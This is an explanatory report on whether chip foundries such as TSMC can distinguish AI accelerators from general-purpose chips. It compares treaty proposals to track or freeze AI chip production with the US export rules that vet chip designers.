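# Telling AI accelerators apart from general-purpose chips at the foundry

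## How a chip is ordered, made and packaged, and what the foundry sees

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes processors for phones, laptops, cars and servers. It also makes most of the world's AI accelerators, chips that mainly do the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models, usually in data centres. Because so few factories can make advanced chips of any kind, people who want to halt or slow AI development often propose starting with those factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would track chip production and two would cap it.

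A selective freeze would stop production of AI accelerators but not of phone, car or server chips. A wholesale freeze would stop everything on a class of production lines, whatever the chips are for. For a selective freeze to work, someone has to recognise an accelerator and block it before it is finished. The foundry could judge each design, or a government could vet the designers. If neither works, the fallback is a wholesale freeze on the newest lines. Whether a selective freeze is feasible depends largely on what each party in the production chain knows about the chips, and on how much accelerators differ from other chips.

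### From the order to the layout

The company that orders a chip is its designer. Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek design chips but own no chip factories, while Intel and Samsung both design and make them. A designer chooses a foundry and a process node early, because that choice constrains nearly everything after it, according to *How a chip is designed*, an introductory essay whose writer disclaims expertise but follows a lecture by Professor Adam Teman. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names like "3-nanometre" label the generation and don't give the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. In practice, a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The foundry sends the designer a process design kit, which holds the data and rules for building on the chosen node.

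At this stage, only the designer knows what the chip will do. Its engineers choose the number of cores, the power limit and the clock speed, then describe the circuit in a hardware description language. A trained reader could tell from this description that the chip contains, for example, a large grid of multipliers. Checking the description often takes more effort than writing it. Software then converts it into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and another program assigns each gate a position on the silicon and routes the wires. The output is the design file, commonly in GDSII format. Sending this file to the foundry is called "tape-out".

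The foundry receives a chip design as geometric shapes. Washington State University's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the format with a tiny circuit, in which one entry gives a layer number and the four coordinates of a rectangle. A modern accelerator takes billions of such shapes. Someone could in principle work out the gates from the shapes and the chip's function from the gates, but how far a foundry could get in practice is disputed.

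A foundry learns about a chip from its customer as well as from the design file. At the advanced nodes, its process engineers work closely with the customer's design team, because the foundry has to tell the designers what it can and cannot manufacture. With a large, familiar customer, it will probably have a good idea of the product long before tape-out. But a customer with something to hide can say less, or lie. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is based on the finding that some buyers misstate what their chips can do and that foundries struggle to check their claims.

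### Masks, wafers and dies

The next step is to turn the design file into photomasks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. Once the masks are made, the designer cannot change plans without losing a lot of money. Refusing an order is therefore least expensive for everyone before mask-making starts, but at that point the foundry has no physical chip to examine.

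Wafer fabrication takes hundreds of steps, according to the trade site Design & Reuse. Lithography prints a pattern, etching removes material, deposition adds it, and the cycle repeats. US rules use the term "front-end fabricator" for a company that provides these services, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same small rectangular circuit, each called a die. The share of dies that work, called the yield, can be well below half while a node is new.

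By this stage the foundry knows the node, the area of the die and how many wafers it has processed. It knows these from making the chips, so the customer cannot misstate them. From the node and the area it can estimate the number of transistors on the die. The Bureau of Industry and Security's formula multiplies the number of transistors that the node can fit into a square millimetre by the area of the die. Apple's A17 phone chip has 183 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die of 100 square millimetres holds about 18 billion transistors, and one of 800 square millimetres holds about 146 billion.

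Such a count is hard to fake, but it doesn't show what a chip is for. Cache memory, processor cores and multiplier arrays all add to it, so a high count shows only that the chip is big.

In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers and had capacity for more than 17 million wafers a year. Most of those products use older nodes and could not be mistaken for modern accelerators. A check that needs an engineer to study each layout at length could cover only a small part of that catalogue, so products would first have to be sorted by something simple, such as node or die size.

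### Packaging and test

A bare die is fragile and has no way to connect to a circuit board. Packaging fixes it to a base, wires it up and encloses it, and final testing sorts good parts from bad. The foundry may do this work itself, or the dies may go to a packaging house, which the industry and the US rules call an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test").

Packaging is routine for ordinary chips, but for an AI accelerator it is the stage where the processor and memory dies are combined. Advanced packaging joins several dies in one package, so closely that they behave much like a single chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, typically places the processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared layer of fine wiring. The HBM comes from a memory maker and never passes through the foundry's processor line. The company that does the packaging sees how many processor dies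 and memory stacks go into the product, but a foundry that ships bare dies elsewhere for packaging does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes how a customer could exploit this gap by ordering a die with a transistor count just below the level that would raise suspicion, then hiring a packaging house to build it into something much more powerful. Packaging the dies at the foundry only partly helps, because contracts can bar a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design. The foundry may therefore handle a chip from wafer to final test without establishing how fast the chip computes. The agency concluded that controls should rely on facts the manufacturers can verify: the node, which the foundry knows at once, and the transistor count of the finished package, which the foundry and packaging house can work out together.

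The designer, in turn, normally sees little or nothing of fabrication and packaging, according to AWS's *Fabrication, packaging, and final product*, a guide for chip-design customers of Amazon's cloud business. No single party routinely sees the whole process.

### What an AI accelerator contains

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices. To get one number of the result, the hardware multiplies each entry in a row of one matrix by the matching entry in a column of the other and adds up the products. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes *n*³ of these multiply-and-add steps, or a billion when *n* = 1,000. The steps are simple and largely independent, so a chip with thousands of small units for multiplying and adding can do thousands of them at once.

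An AI accelerator is built around multiply-and-add units. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that later products have overtaken, is a well-documented example. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Its 528 "tensor cores" are blocks of multiply-and-add units. Memory on the die keeps data close to these units so that they spend less time waiting for it.

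The H100's die cannot hold a large model, so 80 gigabytes of HBM sit beside it in the package. HBM is a stack of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor, and it is valued for how quickly it delivers data. The H100 also has fast links to other accelerators, since the largest models need thousands of chips working together. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the chip costs around $30,000 and that its power and cooling needs suit it to a data centre.

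Some AI accelerators don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The first chips from Groq and Cerebras, two American firms, kept their working memory on the processor silicon instead. HBM is a good sign of an AI accelerator, but a rule that relied on it alone would miss chips like these.

### Phone, car and server chips

A phone chip has a few general processor cores, a graphics processor, circuits for the camera and for video, and a block for AI tasks such as recognising speech or sorting photographs, all on one die. It runs on a battery and uses ordinary low-power memory. Apple says the A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors, about a quarter of the H100's count, and rates its AI block at 35 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. This is more than fifty times Apple's figure, but the comparison is rough because Apple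 does not state the number format it used.

*If Anyone Builds It* puts the advantage of AI chips at tens to thousands of times over consumer CPUs, the general processor cores of an ordinary computer. This somewhat overstates the gap, because phone and laptop chips now also contain AI blocks, which a fair comparison has to include.

Car chips are closer to accelerators. A car that steers itself has to run neural networks on several camera feeds at once, without waiting for a data centre. The chip that Tesla presented in 2019 contains two AI blocks, each with a grid of 96 by 96 multiply-and-add units. Each of a block's 9,216 units does two operations per clock cycle (a multiplication and an addition), so at two billion cycles a second the block performs about 37 trillion operations per second. The die also carries a dozen general processor cores and circuits for handling camera images. Although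 the chip is designed for cars, a large part of it is the same kind of circuitry that fills an accelerator.

Server processors come closest to AI accelerators in size and price. They have dozens of cores or more, large caches and often several dies in one package. They are best at varied work such as databases and web traffic, where each step may depend on the last. Even so, Intel has put matrix units into the cores of its Xeon server processors since 2023, and it has sold a version, the Xeon Max, with 64 gigabytes of HBM in the package. An inspector who identified AI accelerators by their matrix units and HBM would wrongly include the Xeon Max, which Intel sells mainly for scientific computing. Nvidia's graphics cards for gamers raise a similar difficulty because they also have tensor cores, though they use a different type of memory.

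AI accelerators differ from general-purpose chips by degree, in how much of the silicon goes to multiply-and-add units, how fast memory can feed those units, and how well the chip connects to others like it. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off. The US measures, total processing performance and performance density, capture the arithmetic rate and that rate per unit of chip area. Today's flagship accelerators are far from today's phone chips on all three features. The chips that are hard to classify are in cars, servers and gaming computers.

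### Shared production lines and few suppliers

The process node does not separate AI accelerators from general-purpose chips either. In early 2026 the two were still roughly divided by node. *Chip manufacturing*, from the German technology outlet heise, placed Nvidia's accelerators on TSMC's 5-nanometre class and named Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as presumably the largest customers for 3 nanometres. By the second quarter AI processors were filling both classes, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The shares below combine second-quarter figures from TSMC (2026) with third-quarter figures from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*.

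| TSMC node | Share of wafer revenue, Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Some of the chips on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3% | 8% | AMD server processors and AMD AI accelerators (both expected) |
| 3 nm | 30% | 33% | Phone and computer processors; AI accelerators |
| 5 nm | 33% | 28% | Nvidia AI accelerators |
| 7 nm | 11% | 10% | Older phone chips and accelerators |

The mixing looks set to continue. TSMC describes A14, a node still in development, as optimised for high-performance computing, smartphones and AI applications alike.

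TSMC's accounts also split revenue by use. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68 per cent, smartphones 21 per cent and cars 4 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). A year earlier, high-performance computing brought in 57 per cent and smartphones 30 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. Most of that shift presumably reflects AI demand, but the computing category includes more than AI, so its revenue can't be treated as TSMC's AI revenue.

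Very few companies do all this work. TrendForce estimates that TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent. Both estimates include older nodes, so they understate TSMC's share of leading-edge production.

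If Anyone Builds It puts TSMC's share of the chips that matter here at around 90 per cent, without naming a source. A rough calculation from revenue supports a figure close to that. TSMC took in about $40.2 billion in the quarter. Heise estimated for late 2025 that around 85 per cent of TSMC's revenue comes from making wafers, and 77 per cent of its wafer revenue came from nodes of 7 nanometres and below, which gives about $26 billion from those nodes. Samsung and SMIC together earned a little over $6 billion from all their foundry work. Even if all of that came from advanced nodes, which it did not, TSMC would have about 80 per cent of the three companies' advanced-node revenue.

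Chip designers do have alternatives to TSMC. Intel and Samsung each brought a 2-nanometre-class processor to market in the first quarter of 2026, one for laptops and the other for phones, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In *Foundry 2.0*, written for the market research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) reports that Samsung has also won orders for AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3, and a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla. If a freeze bound only TSMC, designers could still go to other foundries, though these have much less capacity.

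HBM is even scarcer. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), three companies make up the whole HBM market. SK Hynix had 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the figures are rounded). China's CXMT has reached a tenth of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory on which HBM is based, but is not listed in the HBM figures.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield, though they give no percentage for its lead. Conventional packaging is spread across many more companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names. All the leading-edge foundries depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers.

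A government that wanted a freeze would therefore have to deal with only a few foundries. Telling accelerators from other chips would be harder, because they share nodes and building blocks, and an order arrives as a file of shapes with a customer's description attached. US export rules in force since 19 November 2026 avoid part of this problem by making the treatment of certain advanced chips depend on who designed them (summarised in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). If a foundry had to refuse AI chips based on the chips themselves, which features could it use to identify them?

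## The first position: refuse or track AI chips and let the rest through

Supporters of selective control would apply it to any chip that has both a large amount of HBM and a lot of hardware for multiplying matrices. Phone, car and server chips would leave the factory as they do now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They want governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers can do it safely, which might take decades.

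The treaty mainly limits training, the computation that produces a new AI model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what went into the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval from inspectors. To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the AI chips are, but they don't have to halt production. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to track AI chips from the factory onwards. A selective freeze, under which foundries would refuse to make AI chips, would also require telling those chips apart from others, so much of the case for tracking applies to it too.

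### What counts as an AI chip

Article II of the draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It lists graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units, and neural processing units of the kind found in phones. Hardware designed for another purpose may also count if it can be effectively repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues leave the precise wording to a future annex.

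This definition is hard to apply to a gaming graphics card. The card was designed mainly for games, which suggests that it is exempt, but it is a GPU and people do use such cards for AI, which suggests that it isn't. A phone chip is easier to classify because, although it contains a neural processing unit, the chip as a whole was not designed primarily for AI.

Scher and colleagues concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they measure the total capacity of a group of chips. They count any chip made at 28 nanometres or better as advanced. Their unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing rate of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express this rate in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure, which is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the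 bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion such steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824.

The treaty covers any group of chips whose combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or whose combined memory exceeds the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s carry. The memory test is meant to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one task over a network. Three ordinary H100 servers in one building, with eight chips each, would exceed the limit.

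The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Running at half their peak 8-bit rate, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the monitored level, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the prohibited level. A prohibited run would therefore be impractically slow for an owner who stayed just under the chip limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would rarely affect hobbyists. A lower limit would be safer, and Scher and colleagues think 8 might prove necessary, but small clusters are harder to find.

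This works in a data centre, where an inspector can add up the chips, but not at a foundry, which makes the same die whether the buyer wants one or ten thousand and may never learn where they end up. The draft still treats AI chips differently from other chips as soon as they are made, so factory inspectors would need the dividing line that Article II leaves undefined.

### From the factory to a declared data centre

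Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of every factory that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would start with fabrication of the processor dies and HBM, then continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

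Members of the agreement could trade other advanced chips freely with one another, but sales to non-members would need authorisation and tracking, even for phone chips. Transfers of AI chips would have a presumption of approval between members and a presumption of denial to non-members. The rules would be stricter for chipmaking machines, which members could transfer only if the treaty's Executive Council (at first the United States and China) agreed unanimously. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip lasts a few years, whereas a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

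Under Article V, which covers data centres, each country would have 120 days to move all clusters above the limit into declared facilities, or to declare the facilities where they already stand. It would then give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix to the same paper allows two years for finding the clusters of 16 to 100 H100s.

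Groups below the limit could stay where they are, and Article V lets private owners keep a few AI chips at home. But Article VI, read literally, sends every newly made AI chip to a declared data centre. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, someone could keep a card bought last year at home but could not take home an identical new one. Whoever writes the annex will have to resolve this conflict, and the decision matters a great deal to the companies that make the cards.

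The draft also has to deal with Taiwan, where TSMC is based, because the island's political status would make signing difficult. Scher and colleagues propose copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

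### Why keep making AI chips at all?

Scher and colleagues would let factories go on making AI chips despite the danger because, they argue, most uses of the chips are safe. Companies could still run existing chatbots, and developers could still build narrow systems for medicine or self-driving cars. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used, with cameras, power measurements and limits on the speed of the links between chips. Slow links help because, with the methods of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does.

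Continued production also gives governments a reason to join the treaty, since only members could own AI chips or the factories that make them. Governments would have less reason to join a treaty that took the chips away from everyone.

Leaving the existing chips and the supply chain in place shortens the "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. If governments dismantled both, Scher and colleagues estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Otherwise, it might need very little time. They accept this risk because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. If tracking proved infeasible, their fallback is a ban on making new AI chips.

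Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues intend the cap to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. A cap of zero would amount to a selective freeze.

### The claim that spillovers would be small

For other chipmakers, the most important claim in Scher and colleagues' draft is that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects". They acknowledge that the same processes produce smartphone chips, but they consider the two kinds of chip easy to tell apart by their HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication hardware, "among other factors". They present this as a description of current chips and expect designs to change.

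They also point to the short list of suppliers: TSMC, the few HBM makers and ASML, with Nvidia designing the vast majority of AI chips. At the time, most of those chips were made on TSMC's 5-nanometre-class processes, which Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants could run. Production has since spread to 3 nanometres. They mention China's emerging domestic supply chain as an exception, but don't think it makes monitoring infeasible.

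An inspector sorting products inside a factory would have to rely on the two hardware features, and Scher and colleagues report no trial of sorting real designs with them. The features would work well for today's flagship accelerators, but they would wrongly include Intel's Xeon Max and miss the first Groq and Cerebras chips.

Elsewhere in the commentary, Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They compare their inspections with those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory. They write that chips are harder to inspect because it is difficult to discern a chip's function from the outside. This is compatible with the claim that chips are easy to tell apart, provided that inspectors see the design or the opened package, but an inspector at the factory gate would learn little.

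The claim is also about monitoring, where a mistake does less harm than it would under a freeze. If inspectors mistook a server processor for an AI chip under the draft treaty, its buyer would face paperwork and perhaps a camera in the server room. Under a freeze, the factory would not make the processor. So even if tracking AI chips has little effect on other chips, that doesn't guarantee the same would be true of refusing to make them.

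Article VIII would also make sorting easier, because it restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. If designers obeyed it, inspectors would see a fairly stable set of designs instead of a new generation every year or two.

### Inspecting factories and approving designs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, lists what governments could do at the factories and grades each measure by technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The researchers call the grades preliminary.

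| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new chip factories | High |
| Control the equipment and materials for making chips | Medium |
| Inspect factories, for example to check that they make only authorised designs or stay under a maximum number of chips | Medium |
| Shut factories down in a way that others can verify | High |
| Check that new chips contain the required control mechanisms | Low |

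Shutting a factory down gets a better grade than inspecting one that stays open. Satellite images and electricity readings can show that a factory has stopped, whereas inspectors at a working factory have to find out what it is making. The grades cover only technology, so they don't include the loss of the factory's other chips.

Restricting foundries to authorised designs is the most interesting item for a selective freeze, although Barnett and colleagues mention it only as an example. Normally a foundry makes whatever a customer orders unless someone objects. Under this rule, it would make only designs that an authority had approved, and an inspector could compare the customer's design file with the approved one. Comparing two files is much easier than working out what a chip does. The authority would have to do the harder work of examining each design before approving it. It would presumably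 start with the advanced nodes, but even there it would need a way to judge the designs.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an inspection in more detail. Human inspectors and cameras would watch the plant. The inspectors would also interview employees, audit the inventory, check the plant's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. Companies along the supply chain would document every transfer and storage of components. Governments might also evaluate one another's chip designs and test the finished chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest this to confirm that chips contain required control mechanisms, but the same access would help inspectors look for an undeclared accelerator.

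Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, while Barnett and colleagues write of dozens of highly advanced factories. Either number is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, by Scher and colleagues' count.

### Why track chips from the factory?

Supporters of tracking think that looking for illicit data centres, instead of regulating the factories, would fail because AI chips are easy to hide once they have left the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They doubt that such a load would stand out, and several such clusters might train a model together.

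Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion in their comparison of treaty proposals. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but below that size the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find.

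If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored facility, governments only have to search for the chips that existed before the agreement, which is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracking at the factory would at least keep that number from growing.

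Koopmanschap and Barten propose to track each AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, to refuse by default any transfer outside the agreement, and to halt production at plants where tracking fails. Governments could halt production everywhere because so few plants exist. But the small number of plants also makes it feasible to monitor every chip, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider a full halt unlikely to be needed. They see little danger from secret plants for now, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

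AI chips could be refused or tracked through the same few suppliers that would make a wholesale freeze enforceable, so a freeze would be unnecessary and the world could keep its supply of phones and servers. This is the best argument against a freeze, but it depends on inspectors knowing which chips to track. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, so they don't address whether consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could be used to break an agreement. They also set aside legal and commercial obstacles. Only three of the eight proposals they compare include factory inspections, so most of the others offer little guidance on sorting chips inside a plant.

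Their support for tracking is also not fully independent. They build on the scheme of Scher and colleagues, whose paper comes from the same institute as the other two papers on this side and shares some authors with them.

### What the position assumes

Selective control needs a definition of "AI chip" that can be applied at the factory. Scher and Thiergart borrowed theirs from US export controls, which were then based on total performance, performance density and whether the maker marketed the chip for data centres. They noted that the US government had already had to revise its criteria once, and they deferred a full analysis of which chips should count. The draft treaty of 2025 leaves the definition to its annex.

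The position also assumes that designers are honest about their chips or that someone can check. The draft treaty helps with checking by extending inspections to packaging, where the HBM joins the processor.

Finally, the chips that are let through must not add up to much AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart worry that people could pool gaming cards for a training run, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled their machines. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better hardware, and training methods that need less communication between machines, could let consumer cards do more of the work.

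Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than two in two years. They want to ban the research behind this trend, and they would consider restricting research into consumer hardware that is good at training. Barnett and colleagues list limits on the sale of personal computers and gaming cards as another option, but they rate the readiness of controls on consumer computing as low.

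## The second position: license the designer instead of judging the design

US export rules for foundries rely on the fact that a foundry can find out who ordered a chip even if it can't tell what the chip does. A foundry must treat almost any advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip until someone the US government trusts vouches for it, so the foundry doesn't have to study the design.

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wants to keep AI chips away from China and certain other countries. BIS did not write them to halt production, and Nvidia and its competitors still make accelerators under them. But they are probably the closest existing model for a selective freeze, because they require foundries to sort real orders for phone, car, server and AI chips.

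US law reaches factories in Taiwan and South Korea through the equipment they use. A foreign-made chip falls under the rules if it, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. According to BIS, production on advanced nodes requires US technology, software and tools, so in practice TSMC and Samsung have to comply.

### The warning sign of 2023

The first controls, issued in October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance. To tell whether an order needed a licence, a foundry had to know how fast the chip would be, and often it had only the customer's word for that.

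In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of "red flags", warning signs that an order might need a licence. Under Red Flag 19, if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to assume that a licence was very likely necessary, whatever the customer claimed. A red flag requires the foundry to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, but doesn't prohibit the order. If the answers leave the foundry in doubt, it should consult BIS or apply for a licence.

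Fifteen months later, BIS judged the flag too weak. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits, and foundries had no guidance for those orders. Dishonest customers could also see from the threshold how large a die they could order without raising the flag.

The HBM condition had a similar gap. A foundry that ships bare dies may never see the HBM, and an accelerator without HBM would not have triggered the flag, whatever its size. BIS also reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

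Under the 2023 system a foundry needed some reason for suspicion before it had to act. BIS reversed this in January 2025.

### The presumption and the three ways out of it

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the 31st. It covers any logic chip made on the 16/14-nanometre node or a smaller one, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whose current-carrying channels stand up from the silicon. When a foundry or packaging house wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a, the US category for the most capable computing chips, and is meant for data centres. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it must follow every rule that applies to AI chips.

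Only foundries and packaging houses have to make this presumption, so a shop that exports phones doesn't have to apply it to the phones' processors. In practice, the presumption matters when a foundry sends dies or finished chips to the designer or to a packaging house.

BIS provided three ways to overcome it.

| Who vouches for the chip | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The designer | The designer has "approved" or "authorised" status |
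| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The finished package is below the transistor limit |
| A packaging house on BIS's approved list | The finished package is below the transistor limit |

The designer's route has no transistor limit. A trusted designer such as Apple can order a very large laptop processor, and the foundry can accept the designer's stated performance to show that the chip is not controlled. If a trusted designer such as Nvidia orders an AI accelerator, the chip stays in category 3A090.a, but a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies move it between factories outside the embargoed countries while they develop and produce it. The January rule restricted this exception to chips from trusted designers.

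The two packaging routes work only for smaller chips. Until 2027, a package qualifies if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, whether or not it contains HBM. After that, the limit stays the same for packages with HBM, but for those without it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The preamble gives no figure for 2028, when the limit of 35 billion presumably still applies.

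BIS considers a product below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but it judges each package separately. A regulator who wanted to freeze the world's supply of AI computing would also need to know how many such packages a customer could buy and connect.

### Who counts as trustworthy

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. It included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Cerebras, which all design AI accelerators; Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone chips; Tesla; the car-chip suppliers NXP and Infineon; and the aircraft maker Boeing. The list covers companies that BIS expects to tell foundries the truth, whatever kind of chip they design.

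A committee of several US agencies decides which companies to approve. It considers a company's record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, where it is headquartered, and its ability to prevent others from misusing or diverting its products. Applicants must disclose their ownership, and officials may want to visit. Approved companies must report material changes promptly, and the government can suspend or revoke their status. A company that is not approved faces no new licence requirement as a result and can reapply later.

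A company cannot join if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reasons that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

BIS also created a looser status, the authorised designer. At first it was open to any company with headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, A:1 and A:5, which are largely US partners in export control. The company could not have a base or parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and it had to let the foundry pass on information about it. The foundry uses a BIS form to check, for example, whether the order names a freight forwarder as its final destination or whether someone seems to be paying too much, and any "yes" left unresolved is a red flag.

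Every quarter, the foundry also reports which controlled or presumed-controlled chips it has sold for each authorised designer, with product names and quantities. BIS put this duty on foundries because so few of them can make such chips. A government planning a freeze would want this kind of production register, but the present one has a large gap because foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers, which include the biggest accelerator companies. BIS could impose reporting on them if it became concerned.

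The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the looser status to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, only companies that had applied for full approval would have it, and only for 180 days from their application. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the deadline to 31 December 2026. A company that applied on that day would keep the status until 29 June 2027.

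The stated reasons for the extension were that companies needed more time to apply and officials needed more time to process applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to produce 75 more requests for an official opinion and 20 more approved designers. Both numbers are small even compared with the 534 customers TSMC had in 2025, many of which buy only older nodes. The main practical attraction of licensing the designer is that vetting companies takes far less work than examining TSMC's 12,682 products.

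### How big a chip the limit allows

The foundry can apply the limit without counting transistors by using BIS's formula, which multiplies node density by die area. The largest permitted area for a single die is therefore the transistor limit divided by the node's density. If a package contains several dies, the foundry adds their transistor counts.

Transistor densities from real chips give a rough idea of the result. By Nvidia's figures, its P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, or 25 million per square millimetre, and its A100 has 54.2 billion on 826, or 66 million. The H100 works out at 98 million, and Apple's A17 has 183 million.

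| Node class | Chip used for the density | Transistors per mm² | Largest die under 30 billion | Largest die under 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | Nvidia P100 | 25 million | about 1,200 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 | 66 million | about 460 mm² | about 610 mm² |
| 5 nm | Nvidia H100 | 98 million | about 305 mm² | about 405 mm² |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 | 183 million | about 165 mm² | about 220 mm² |

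These areas are too large because BIS's formula uses the density that a node can achieve, and real chips fall short of it. If a node can achieve 1.5 times the density of the chip in the table, the permitted area shrinks by a third. The drop between the last two rows also partly reflects a change of product, since phone chips tend to be denser than large accelerators.

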